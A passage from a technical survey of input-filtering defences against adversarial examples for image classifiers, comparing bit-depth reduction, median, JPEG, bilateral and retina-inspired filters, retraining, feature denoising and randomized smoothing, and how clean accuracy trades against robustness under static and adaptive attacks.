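Reducing colour to 5 bits lowers clean accuracy by 0.3 points from the unfiltered 69.70% in the same comparison. Xu and colleagues also give 68.36% as the general accuracy of their ImageNet network, which would make the filter seem to improve clean accuracy by a point, but that figure probably comes from a different set of images.

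Comparing neighbouring settings shows whether a stronger filter is worth the loss in clean accuracy. On ImageNet, going from 5 bits to 4 lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points and raised accuracy under attack by 21.6. Enlarging the median window from 2×2 to 3×3 lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 points and average accuracy under attack by 0.9. The 3×3 window did worse against seven of the nine attacks but better against FGSM (33% versus 22%) and repeated FGSM (41% versus 28%), so testing with only those two would have favoured the larger window.

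The 2×2 median filter smooths less than its size suggests. Its window holds four pixels, so there are two middle values, and Xu and colleagues' filter outputs the larger. A dark line one pixel wide fills two of the four pixels in any window that covers it, so the filter outputs the brighter background and erases the line. A bright line of the same width also fills two pixels, but the filter outputs the line's value and widens the line to two pixels. The 3×3 filter erases both lines.

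Rounding leaves the average size of a perturbation unchanged when pixel values are evenly spread, however coarse the levels are. With 4-bit colour, the levels are 17 steps apart. If an attacker raises a colour value by 2 steps, the rounded value changes only about 2 times in 17, but then it jumps by 17, so the average change over many pixels is still 2. This may be why rounding did so little against FGSM on ImageNet. The attack changed values by about 2 steps, and accuracy was 5% with 4-bit colour and 1% without a filter.

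Xu and colleagues used these filters in a detector and did not recommend any of them as a defence on its own. The detector classifies each image with and without the filter and flags it if the two sets of class probabilities differ by more than a threshold. They set the threshold so that the detector flagged at most 5% of clean images in the tuning set. The share of successful static attacks that the detector caught shows the rise and fall over a wider range of bit depths.

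| Bits per colour channel | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 44.6% | 66.4% |
| 3 | 40.9% | 75.1% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 29.3% |
| 1 | 1.3% | 8.3% |

With 1 or 2 bits, the filter completely changed the network's answers on many clean images, so Xu and colleagues had to set the detector's threshold close to its maximum. The detector then missed most attacks.

Their tests of non-local means also show that the filter's strength is more worth sweeping than the size of its search window. Doubling the strength from 2 to 4 raised the detection rate on ImageNet from 61.8% to 74.7%, while enlarging the window from 11×11 to 13×13 changed the rate by less than half a percentage point.

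### The same window on small and large images

An ImageNet image is seven times as wide as a CIFAR-10 image. If a dog fills half of each, its eye might cover a single pixel in the small image and a 7×7 square in the large one. A 3×3 median filter deletes the single pixel but removes only the four corner pixels of the square. Comparable damage to the large image would require a window of about 21×21.

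An attacker can vary the perturbation from pixel to pixel whether the image is small or large, so a 3×3 window removes about as much fine perturbation from either. But it removes much more of the object from a small image, so a window that works well on ImageNet can be far too strong for the smaller images in CIFAR-10.

Xu and colleagues' figures only weakly support matching window size to image size. The 2×2 median filter lowered clean accuracy by 5.55 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.30 on ImageNet, but the loss was about 6% of the originally correct answers on both. The two networks and tasks also differ in much more than image size. On MNIST, whose 28×28-pixel images are even smaller, the same filter lowered accuracy by only 0.15 points. Handwritten digits have thick strokes on a plain background, so they contain little detail for a small window to destroy. The size of the finest detail the classifier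 needs is therefore a better guide to window size than the size of the image.

### Matching the blur to the attack

Ziyadinov and Tereshonok added FGSM perturbations to test images and then applied a Gaussian filter, varying the strength of both. They ran 441 tests for each combination of network and dataset, using a small network with about 915,000 weights and the larger EfficientNetB3. Because blur makes images unfamiliar to a network, they also trained networks on a mixture of sharp and blurred images. Stronger attacks needed wider filters, and filtering at any width was less effective against the strongest attacks. The best width also depended on the network and the images.

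They then chose one width for each combination, expressed as a percentage of the image size. The table shows the results for a perturbation of 20% of the brightness range, or 51/255. Natural Images contains 6,899 photographs in eight classes, and Rock-Paper-Scissors contains 2,188 pictures of hand gestures.

| Network and dataset | Chosen filter size | Accuracy without filter | Accuracy with filter |
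|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, Natural Images | 10% | 18.8% | 89.4% |
| Small network, Rock-Paper-Scissors | 8% | 57.6% | 73.8% |
| EfficientNetB3, Natural Images | 7% | 25.0% | 88.1% |
| EfficientNetB3, ImageNet | 7% | 48.1% | 72.0% |

Ziyadinov and Tereshonok chose the filter width that maximised the sum of the accuracies over all attack strengths, including zero, which represents clean images. If the 441 tests consisted of 21 attack strengths and 21 filter widths, clean accuracy had a weight of about 5%. That weighting suits a system in which attackers have perturbed about 95% of the inputs. For most systems it would select too strong a filter. Ziyadinov and Tereshonok write that clean accuracy drops only slightly, but their table of results has no figures for it.

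The attack also appears to have been weak. EfficientNetB3 without a filter still classified 69.9% of ImageNet pictures correctly when the attack's strength was 15% of the brightness range, or 38/255. In Xu and colleagues' test, FGSM at about 2/255 reduced their ImageNet network's accuracy to 1%. The networks differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Ziyadinov and Tereshonok warn that the filter may not work against low-frequency attacks.

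### JPEG quality in two studies from 2026

Newer systems show a similar pattern. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) attacked three detectors of AI-generated pictures. These detectors pass a picture through part of an image generator and measure how closely the output matches the original, since generators reproduce their own pictures better than real photographs. The attack perturbs a generated picture so that it is reproduced less accurately and passes for real.

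In tests by Demchenko and colleagues, JPEG compression at quality 90 slightly improved detection under attack at every perturbation limit tested, from 2/255 to 8/255. At lower qualities, the damage to the pictures outweighed this benefit, and blur had a similar effect. Both filters made detection worse when there was no attack. The researchers measured detection as the probability that a detector ranks a random generated picture as more suspicious than a random real one, so the size of the effect can't be converted into clean or robust accuracy. They computed the attacks without accounting for compression or blur, and used only 300 generated and 100 real pictures.

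The same JPEG setting can also reduce clean accuracy by very different amounts in models that do the same job. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) tested two models that receive a screenshot and an instruction and choose where to click. On 1,272 tasks without an attack, JPEG at quality 75 lowered OS-Atlas's accuracy from 84.20% to 79.25% and UGround's from 88.29% to 87.50%. A designer who allowed a loss of at most one percentage point could use this setting with UGround but not with OS-Atlas.

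### A tuning procedure

These results suggest the following way to choose a strength:

1. Fix a clean-accuracy budget, the largest loss on unperturbed images that the application can tolerate. Doing this first prevents an impressive result under attack from justifying a loss that users would not accept.
2. Set aside two groups of labelled images that the classifier has not trained on, one for tuning and one for the final test. Both should resemble the images that the system will receive.
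3. Measure clean accuracy on the tuning images at every strength, starting with the filter switched off. This requires no attack and is cheap, so the sweep can be fine. Discard every strength that exceeds the budget.
4. At each remaining strength, compute a new adaptive attack on the filter and classifier together, with the same perturbation limit and at least the same number of steps. Test the images from neighbouring strengths as well, and count an image as robust only if it survives all of them.
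5. Plot both accuracies against strength and choose from this curve, with "off" as one of the candidates. If two settings give nearly the same robust accuracy, take the weaker filter.
6. Measure both accuracies again on the final test images, with a new attack, in case the winning setting won partly by chance.

The designer's limit on lost clean accuracy determines how many test images are needed. Suppose a filter causes errors on 3% of clean images and corrects errors on 2%, a net loss of one percentage point. With 1,000 images, the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 2.4, too wide to tell whether the filter meets a limit of one or two points. With 10,000 images, it runs from a loss of 0.6 points to a loss of 1.4.

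Step 4 takes the most computation. Reusing images attacked at one setting for the others would take less, but a perturbation made for a 3×3 window may fail at 5×5 just because the filter has changed. Accuracy would then seem to rise with strength even if a new attack would succeed equally often at both settings.

### How a static attack selects the wrong strength

In the following invented example, a filter has four settings and the designer has a clean-accuracy budget of five points.

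| Setting | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under static attack | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 89% | 30% | 13% |
| 2 | 87% | 52% | 16% |
| 3 | 85% | 64% | 12% |
| 4 | 80% | 60% | 9% |

The budget rules out setting 4. Setting 2 is more accurate than setting 3 on both clean images and images attacked by someone who knows the filter. A designer who relied on the static-attack test would choose setting 3, because it has the highest accuracy of the remaining settings on that test.

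Setting 2 has the highest robust accuracy within the budget, but it may not be the best choice. If attackers have perturbed 20% of the inputs, its overall accuracy is 72.8%, compared with 73.0% for the undefended system and 73.8% for setting 1. The five-point budget was too large for this attack rate, so it helps to apply the break-even formula to the finished curve as well.

The Gaussian example shows why the two curves can peak at different strengths. The static attacker used a fine pattern, which a moderate blur removes. An adaptive attacker can use a coarse pattern that repeats every 16 pixels, as the evidence in the picture does. If this pattern takes away only 7 points instead of 12, the correct label has 3 points without a filter, below the required 4. Blur shrinks the evidence and the attack by the same factor, so widening the filter lowers the score further, and the best strength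 against this attacker is zero.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, found a similar contrast in seven networks that analyse images of human tissue. A low-pass filter largely stopped a perturbation computed without it. When the researchers took the filter into account in computing the perturbation, accuracy dropped sharply on all seven networks, even with the filter in place. They also judged that the filter blurred the tissue too much for diagnosis, a problem that a stronger setting would worsen.

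## Placing the filter and training the classifier with it

A designer can put a filter in front of a trained classifier, train the classifier on filtered images, or build the filter into the network. The first option needs no further training, but the classifier receives filtered images that it wasn't trained on. Training on filtered images removes that problem, but the resulting network works properly only with the filter in place. A filter inside the network smooths the feature maps, the grids of numbers that each layer passes to the next.

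### Five filters, before and after retraining

Guo and colleagues tried the first two placements with a ResNet-50 that classifies about 76% of clean ImageNet images correctly. They kept the settings of their five transformations fixed throughout:

- Cropping averages the network's answers for 30 random crops of 90×90 pixels, each enlarged to 224×224.
- Bit-depth reduction keeps 3 bits per colour channel.
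- JPEG compression uses quality 75.
- Total variation minimization drops half of the pixels.
- Quilting uses 5×5 patches from a database of one million.

With a filter in front of it, the ordinary network correctly classified 40–60% of statically attacked images when the filter was cropping, and 30–40% when it was total variation minimization or quilting. Guo and colleagues note that quilting also severely lowered clean accuracy. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Gao, 2021) reports clean accuracy for two of the other filters without retraining. JPEG at quality 75 lowered a ResNet-v2-50's accuracy from 65.4% to 60.5%, and total variation minimization lowered it to 58.2%. An Inception-v4 started at 78% and lost 4 points with either filter.

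Guo and colleagues then trained new ResNet-50 networks on transformed images. Cropping needed no new network, because ordinary training already used random crops. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under four attacks. The attacks were computed on the network being tested, but without its filter. On average, the L2 norm of the perturbation was 6% of the image's.

| Filter | Clean accuracy | FGSM | Repeated FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
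|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 65.4% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 44.9% | 41.1% |
| Total variation minimization | 66.3% | 31.4% | 41.0% | 44.7% | 48.4% |
| Quilting | 69.7% | 39.6% | 33.2% | 34.5% | 30.5% |

Retraining helped quilting most. Quilting had badly damaged clean accuracy in front of the ordinary network, but with retraining it lowered accuracy by about 6 points, less than total variation minimization or cropping did. Total variation minimization still lowered it by about 10 points, more than Zhang and Gao measured without any retraining. The networks differ, so this doesn't show that retraining was useless, but a substantial loss remained. Cropping reduced accuracy by almost 11 points even though the network had been trained on crops, probably because a 90×90 crop shows only 16% of the picture.

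The gain in robust accuracy from retraining is easy to overestimate. When Guo and colleagues reused images attacked on the ordinary ResNet-50, a similar quilting network classified 64–66% correctly. When they computed new attacks on the retrained network, still without the filter, accuracy fell to 31–40%. Much of the apparent benefit therefore came from computing the attacks on a different network from the one being tested. Athalye and colleagues later used adaptive attacks that also took the filter into account, and these eliminated the remaining benefit.

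Guo and colleagues recovered some clean accuracy by averaging predictions. They gave half of the weight to the quilting network's prediction and the other half to the predictions for ten random total variation reconstructions. Clean accuracy rose from 70.1% to 72.4%, but each image had to be classified eleven times. Averaging helps because different filters damage different details, so their errors partly cancel.

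### Training on several compression levels

A network that has learned from images at one JPEG quality does best at that quality. Das and colleagues proposed "vaccinating" a classifier in 2017 by letting several compression levels vote on the answer. Zhang and Gao built on this method and fine-tuned a chain of networks. The first starts from an ordinary pretrained network and learns from images at quality 90, the next starts from the result and learns at quality 80, and so on down to 30. The training loss gives a weight of 0.9 to the original image and 0.1 to a compressed copy with Gaussian noise added:

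loss = 0.9 · loss(original) + 0.1 · loss(compressed + noise)

Even with that weighting, networks from late in the chain did poorly on high-quality images. The network for quality 50, for example, was bad at classifying uncompressed originals. Zhang and Gao therefore kept five networks (the original and those for qualities 90, 70, 50 and 30) and averaged their confidence in each label.

They also changed JPEG to compress the red, green and blue channels directly, without first converting them to brightness and colour. This version rounds wave patterns in steps of 16 where the picture's own detail dominates and 50 where the perturbation is relatively strong. They searched for the combination that best resisted attack while lowering clean accuracy by at most 1%.

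| Defence of a ResNet-v2-50 | Clean accuracy | FGSM, 2/255 | FGSM, 8/255 | Repeated FGSM, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 17.5% | 13.2% | 9.5% |
| JPEG, quality 75, no retraining | 60.5% | 41.1% | 21.1% | 50.0% |
| Total variation minimization, no retraining | 58.2% | 44.7% | 22.7% | 48.8% |
| Five fine-tuned networks | 66.5% | 56.4% | 28.2% | 64.8% |

The five networks together scored 1.1 points higher on clean images than the undefended network. Averaging several networks usually raises accuracy by itself, so compression may still have lowered it. A fair baseline would be five ordinary networks averaged together, which Zhang and Gao did not test. The static attacks were also weak. Under repeated FGSM at 2/255, the defence scored 68.0%, higher than its clean accuracy.

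When Zhang and Gao ran BPDA against the same defence on an Inception-v4, accuracy was 60%, compared with 0–2% for JPEG, total variation minimization and *Feature Distillation*. They explain that an attacker would struggle to find one smooth function that imitates five different compressions. But the simplest form of BPDA needs no such function, because it passes the gradient back as if the filter had changed nothing. An attacker could compute this gradient through each network and add the results, so the 60% probably overstates the protection.

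A single network trained on noisy, compressed images also did surprisingly well against PGD. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, it reached 64.0% accuracy on clean images and 28.4% under attack, while a fast form of adversarial training reached 55.5% and 30.3%. If these figures hold, the network was 8.5 points more accurate on clean images and only 1.9 points less accurate under attack. Zhang and Gao do not say whether the attack passed through the compression, which matters because Goodfellow and colleagues had found random noise to be a poor substitute for adversarial images in training.

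### Smoothing the feature maps

A fixed blur straight after the first convolution has the same effect as blurring the image, except at the borders, as long as the convolution skips no positions. This is because a convolution and a blur both add up neighbouring values with the same weights at every position, so they can be applied in either order. The placement starts to matter once the network has applied a nonlinear step, such as setting negative values to zero. BlurNet is an early defence that filters feature maps.

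*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* uses a more selective block, which designers can insert between the layers of a network:

output(p) = x(p) + W · Σ w(p, q) · x(q) / Σ w(p, q)

Here x(p) is the list of feature values at position p, and the sums run over all positions q. The block works in three steps:

1. It applies non-local means to the features, with more weight w(p, q) on positions whose features resemble those at p.
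2. It multiplies the averaged features by a learned matrix W. This is a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the values at each position without looking at its neighbours.
3. It adds the result to the original features, through what is called a residual connection.

The residual connection protects clean accuracy, as the direct path does in *DRIFT*. Suppose a feature has the value 10 and an attack raises it to 12, an error of 20%. If the average over similar positions is still 10 and W passes it on unchanged, the output is 22 instead of 20, so the block halves the relative error to 10% without deleting anything. But if the attack shifts all similar positions together, the average moves too and the error stays at 20%.

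This block relies on adversarial training. In *First Line of Defense*, Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2025) tried to do without it by changing only the first layer. Their adversarial noise filter enlarges the layer's learned windows from 3×3 to 15×15 pixels, which is 22% of a CIFAR-10 image. In a ResNet20, it also increases the number of windows from 16 to 256. It then replaces each value with the largest in a 5×5 neighbourhood. They expected the large windows to average out noise, as a wide blur does.

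The table gives their results for networks trained only on clean images, with a perturbation limit of 1/255. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. The break-even attack rates can be calculated from the other columns.

| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary → new first layer | AutoAttack, ordinary → new first layer | Break-even rate |
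|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 91.3% → 83.1% | 12.4% → 55.1% | 16% |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-10 | 92.3% → 87.1% | 42.2% → 62.3% | 20% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 92.4% → 80.4% | 43.8% → 60.4% | 42% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 77.9% → 62.2% | 10.9% → 41.1% | 34% |
| ResNet50, TinyImageNet | 69.7% → 61.0% | 24.1% → 28.1% | 69% |

The clean losses, from 5 to almost 16 points, are large for a perturbation limit of 1/255, an eighth of the usual 8/255. Suresh and colleagues point out that an adversarially trained ResNet20 did worse both on clean images (70.3%) and under AutoAttack (36.5%). But its developers had trained it to resist perturbations of 8/255, which lowered its accuracy in exchange for protection that this test didn't measure. A gentler method from Lukasik and colleagues, which discourages high frequencies in the network's learned filters, kept 90.5% clean accuracy and reached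 29.1% under AutoAttack. Its break-even rate is about 4%, so it is the better choice where attacks are rare.

In four of the five networks in the table, single-step FGSM reduced the new design's accuracy slightly more than 40-step PGD did, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. AutoAttack, which includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, was stronger than both, so its figures are the ones to use.

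On full-size ImageNet, the new layer gave no real protection by itself, so Suresh and colleagues added adversarial training with a single attack step. The network then scored 61.7% on clean images and 53.0% under AutoAttack at 1/255. The same network with an ordinary first layer scored 64.4% and 1.1%. However, this second network scored 42.4% under FGSM, a single-step attack, which suggests that its training had taught it to resist only single-step attacks. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much the new layer contributed.

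### A filter modelled on the retina

Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, took their filter from biology. Light-sensitive cells in the eye exchange current through gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between neighbours. The filter simulates one cell per pixel, with voltage V:

c · dV(p)/dt = I(p) + g · Σ (V(q) − V(p)) − leak

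I(p) is the current that the pixel's brightness causes, the sum runs over neighbouring cells, c is a constant, and g sets the smoothing strength. Current flows from higher to lower voltage, so neighbouring values become more alike. This resembles anisotropic diffusion, except that g is the same everywhere, so the filter also smooths across strong edges. The simulation runs for 300 milliseconds, and each cell's peak voltage becomes the value of its filtered pixel.

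Yue and colleagues kept this filter fixed and trained three networks behind it. Under PGD, their accuracy was 47.5%, 68.4% and 43.6%, while networks with JPEG compression or bit-depth reduction fell to about 10%. Training on images with random black and white pixels raised two of the three results to over 83%. Those two networks did worse under single-step FGSM, at 75.7% and 79.4%, although it is a weaker attack than PGD.

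When Yue and colleagues rewrote the simulation as a 600-layer network and let the attack's gradient pass through it, both attacks succeeded and the gain in robustness disappeared. They conclude that the filter probably masks the true gradient. They also suggest that human vision benefits from a similar arrangement, because the brain sends no feedback to the retina. Engineers can't rely on this, because an attacker with a copy of the filter can compute the gradient through it.

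### Noise and a bilateral filter, trained with the network

Stalder and colleagues combined filtering with random noise during both training and use, reasoning that each fails in different cases. Even their idealised filter fails if the region of misclassified images begins very close to the clean image. Noise pushes the attacked image in a random direction, which works if that region is a thin strand but not if it surrounds the attacked image on all sides.

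They trained an EfficientNet-B0 with each variant on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenet10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The bilateral filter ran ten times in a row. The noise on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of about 0.18, or 46 brightness steps. The attacks were a ten-step version of PGD and a longer version that also averages over the noise. Both limited the perturbation to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on Imagenet10.

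| Filter and noise | CIFAR-10: clean | PGD | PGD, averaged | Imagenet10: clean | PGD | PGD, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 87.9% | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| Bilateral | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 86.7% | 27.0% | 28.1% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 87.4% | 38.2% | 36.1% |
| Noise, then bilateral | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% | 86.6% | 37.9% | 37.1% |
| Bilateral, then noise | 67.5% | 28.1% | 15.1% | 85.5% | 39.8% | 39.1% |

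On CIFAR-10, the bilateral filter alone lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points and raised accuracy under PGD by only 0.8, so the break-even attack rate was about 87%. JPEG at quality 25 was no better, with a loss of 4.5 points and a gain of 0.4. On Imagenet10, the bilateral filter lowered clean accuracy by only 1.2 points and raised accuracy under PGD by 16.1, for a break-even rate of about 7%.

Larger images probably explain part of this difference, because a small window destroys less of a large object. But the perturbation limit on Imagenet10 was also half as large, and the filter had different settings. On CIFAR-10 its contrast setting was 0.1 for the first pass and 0.05 for the rest, so it preserved even fairly weak edges. On Imagenet10 the settings were 10 and 0.5. If colour values ran from 0 to 1 there too, a setting of 10 gives all pixels in the window almost the same weight whatever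 their colour, so the first pass was practically a mean filter and the later ones preserved only the strongest edges. The good result on Imagenet10 therefore provides little evidence about the value of preserving edges.

On CIFAR-10, combining noise with the filter raised accuracy under PGD by 36.3 points, more than the sum of their separate gains of 0.8 and 25.3 points. Clean accuracy fell by 6.6 points, less than the 11.5-point sum of the separate losses. Imagenet10 shows no such effect: noise alone lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, and adding the filter changed robust accuracy by no more than the variation between training runs. Stalder and colleagues suspect that each method alone had already reached most of the possible gain.

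The filter can also run more often in use than in training. With ten passes in training and fifty in use, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell another half point to 67.4%, and accuracy under the averaged attack rose from 18.9% to 30.8%. Fifty passes may also make the gradient less useful to the attacker. The averaging used only two random draws per step, so a more thorough attack might show a smaller improvement.

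Adversarial training without a filter still gave the better balance in most of these tests. A fast version reached 71.0% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 40.3% under the averaged attack. Noise and filtering did better against the Carlini-Wagner attack, with 56.6% accuracy at fifty passes compared with 20.9% for adversarial training.

### Noise before or after the filter

If noise is added before filtering, the filter removes some of it, so the classifier receives a cleaner image. If the filter comes first, it shrinks the perturbation, and the noise added afterwards reaches the classifier at full strength. Stalder and colleagues argue that filtering first may disrupt attacks more but also leaves the classifier with more noise to handle. Their theory therefore suggests higher clean accuracy when noise is added first, but makes no prediction for robust accuracy.

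With noise first, clean accuracy was 0.4 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points higher on Imagenet10. Under the averaged attack, accuracy with noise first was 3.8 points higher on CIFAR-10 but 2.0 points lower on Imagenet10, where results varied by two to three points between runs. Noise first is the safer default, though the evidence comes from one type of network and one type of filter.

### Median filtering in front of adversarially trained networks

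Yin and colleagues found low-frequency perturbations against adversarially trained networks, and PixelDefend failed in Athalye and colleagues' tests. These results give reason to doubt that a filter adds much to adversarial training.

Another entry in the 2017 competition that the guided denoiser won seemed to show the opposite. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) includes a section by Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who placed fourth among the defences. He put a 2×2 median filter in front of several adversarially trained ImageNet networks and averaged their outputs. The attacks had a limit of 16/255 and did not take the filter into account.

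| Networks the attacker used | Errors without filter | Errors with filter |
|---|---|---|
| The same adversarially trained networks | 100% | 39.4% |
| Those networks and ordinary ones | 99.4% | 43.1% |
| Ordinary networks only | 28.8% | 35.0% |

The filter helped greatly when the attacker had fitted the perturbation to the defended networks, but did slight harm when the perturbation came from other networks. A plausible explanation is that a closely fitted perturbation depends on exact pixel values, which the filter disturbs. A perturbation that transfers between networks depends less on those values, so it survives while the filter still damages the image. The percentages are consistent with a test on only 160 images, so the harm in the last row would amount to about ten images.

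Berdibekov writes that median filtering "does not harm classification accuracy on clean examples", but his supporting results cover only attacked images. Xu and colleagues measured a 4.3-point loss in clean accuracy for a median filter of the same size on an ordinary ImageNet network. Adversarially trained networks may tolerate the filter better, but Berdibekov's results don't show whether they do. He also reports that other contestants developed smoothed perturbations during the contest, which fooled smoothing defences up to 50–60% of the time.

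### A bilateral filter as a trainable layer

In *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks*, Ratzlaff and Li (2018) made the filter part of the network. They used a version of the bilateral filter that has exact gradients, so training can adjust its width and contrast setting along with the network's weights. An attacker can use the same gradients, which makes an adaptive attack straightforward.

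Ratzlaff and Li first added the layer to pretrained ImageNet networks without adversarial training and attacked the whole system. On Inception-v3, with perturbations limited to 5% of the brightness range, the layer lowered FGSM's success rate from 73.2% to 30.2%. A ten-step attack succeeded on only 21.0% of images. When they raised the limit to half of the brightness range, the ten-step attack still failed on 29% of images, which is a sign of gradient masking. These results therefore don't establish that the layer protects a network without adversarial training.

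The results with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 are more credible. Ratzlaff and Li used the same architecture as Mądry and colleagues, a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 20 PGD steps. Clean accuracy was 87.1% with the layer and 87.3% without it. Adding the layer raised accuracy under PGD from 45.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy under FGSM from 56.1% to 55.2%. Losing 0.2 points of clean accuracy and gaining 4.8 points under PGD gives a break-even rate of 4%. PGD was stronger than FGSM, as expected. On MNIST it was weaker, with accuracy of 98.0% under PGD and 95.5% under FGSM, so some masking is likely.

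Ratzlaff and Li suspected that small images limited the filter's performance because edges are less distinct in them. They expected it to do better on larger photographs but thought adversarial training on ImageNet would take too much computation to try.

### Noise and filtering with modern adversarial training

Stalder and colleagues updated the combination by training wide residual networks, a broad variant of ResNet, on attacked images with noise and bilateral filtering in place. They followed a recent method that adds millions of images from a diffusion model to the CIFAR-10 training set. Each pair of figures in the table compares a network without and with the defence. Where noise is used, AutoAttack averages over it.

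| Network and training length | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4, 400 epochs | 87.44% → 86.32% | 58.28% → 62.36% | 22% |
| WRN-28-10, 400 epochs | 88.96% → 88.24% | 61.60% → 67.2% | 11% |
| WRN-28-10, 2,400 epochs | 90.12% → 90.52% | 64.40% → 70.9% | 0% |
| WRN-82-12, 3,000 epochs | 93.04% → 90.12% | 71.41% → 73.00% | 65% |

The longer-trained WRN-28-10 scored 73.08% against AutoAttack when the attack did not average over the defence's randomness, so ignoring that randomness would have overstated the gain in robustness by about 2 points. The rise of 0.4 points in clean accuracy is too small to count as an improvement, because Stalder and colleagues had the resources to train each network only once. But the defence evidently did little harm to this network's clean accuracy, whereas the same approach had lowered the EfficientNet-B0's by more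 than 6 points. An adversarially trained network probably makes little use of the faint detail that noise and filtering destroy, so losing that detail lowers its accuracy less.

More filtering also improved clean accuracy in one comparison. Stalder and colleagues raised the number of filter passes on the WRN-28-10 with 400 epochs from 10 to 20 in training and from 50 to 80 in use. Clean accuracy rose from 87.70% to 88.24%, and accuracy under the averaged attack rose from 63.68% to 67.2%, presumably because the extra passes removed more of the added noise. All of these networks used both noise and the filter, so the results don't show how much the filter contributes by itself.

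The largest network is the exception, with a clean accuracy 2.9 points below that of the same architecture without the defence. Stalder and colleagues took the undefended figures from another team's work. They attribute most of the gap to slight differences in training and to their using 50 million generated images instead of 150 million. This explanation is plausible, because their own undefended networks also scored slightly below published results, and the defence reduced the WRN-28-10's clean accuracy little or not at all. But they did not train the largest network without the defence, so the cause remains uncertain.

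This network also produced the headline result, 74.32% robust accuracy under standard AutoAttack. The best earlier network of its kind had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. With averaging over the noise, the new network's robust accuracy falls to 73.00%, so it is behind the earlier one on both measures, though it needed much less training.

Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that gradient masking inflates some of their results. The defence seemed especially strong against L2 attacks and perturbations beyond 8/255, although the networks had been trained on neither. To check this, they designed an attack that computes its gradient through the bilateral filter but leaves out the noise. Under this attack, the unusually large advantage at high perturbation limits disappeared, but a gain of at least 5.5 points remained at the standard limit.

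They describe the noise-free filtered image as the true average of the defence's output, because the noise averages to zero. This would be exact for a mean filter, but it is only an approximation for this defence because a bilateral filter's weights depend on differences between pixels, which noise changes. A closer approximation might lower the remaining gain. They also note that masking hinders the PGD attack used during training, so the networks may have learned from weaker adversarial images than intended.

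A hundred passes of the filter need only about 36 million operations per image, compared with 52 billion for the largest network. Stalder and colleagues estimate that networks with the defence reach a given robust accuracy with 15% to 50% of the usual training computation, but they based this on AutoAttack without averaging, which overstates the saving. The advantage also shrinks as networks and training runs grow. One explanation they give is that a large network may learn similar transformations by itself, in which case the filter would mainly save training time.

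## Adding noise before denoising

A defender can't know which perturbation an attacker will choose, but can add heavy random noise of a known kind to every incoming image and train a denoiser to remove it. The noise also masks the perturbation, which is usually much smaller. *Denoised Smoothing* describes this as turning adversarial defence into a problem of removing Gaussian noise. Stalder and colleagues used a bilateral filter to remove the noise, but a neural network can learn to do it from examples.

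The amount of noise sets the strength of such a defence. More noise hides larger perturbations but also more of the image, and a denoiser can only estimate what is missing.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use noise without a denoiser. They turn a classifier f into a classifier g, which returns the label f gives most often to noisy copies of the image. The noise is Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ for every image.

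Let pA be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, A, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that no perturbation with an L2 norm below R can change the answer of g, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share p of the distribution below it. For pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, so R is 1.28σ. Doubling the noise would double the radius if pA stayed at 0.9. The last column of the table shows how far pA can fall before the extra noise brings no benefit, assuming all the other copies get the runner-up's label.

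| Noise level σ | R for pA = 0.9 | pA that gives R = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 74% |
| 1.0 | 1.28 | 63% |

The proof considers the worst classifier that fits the known probabilities. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, the boundary between the two labels runs straight across the direction of the shift, and the attacker pushes the cloud towards it. The share of copies with label A then falls to

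Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a point. With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, a perturbation of size 0.32 lowers the share from 90% to 74%. At 0.64 it reaches 50%, and the vote is tied. The proof makes no assumptions about f or about how the attacker finds δ, so the guarantee covers adaptive attacks, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

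1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most frequent label.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how often that label appears.
3. Calculate a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the label and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(pA), using the bound in place of pA. Otherwise, abstain.

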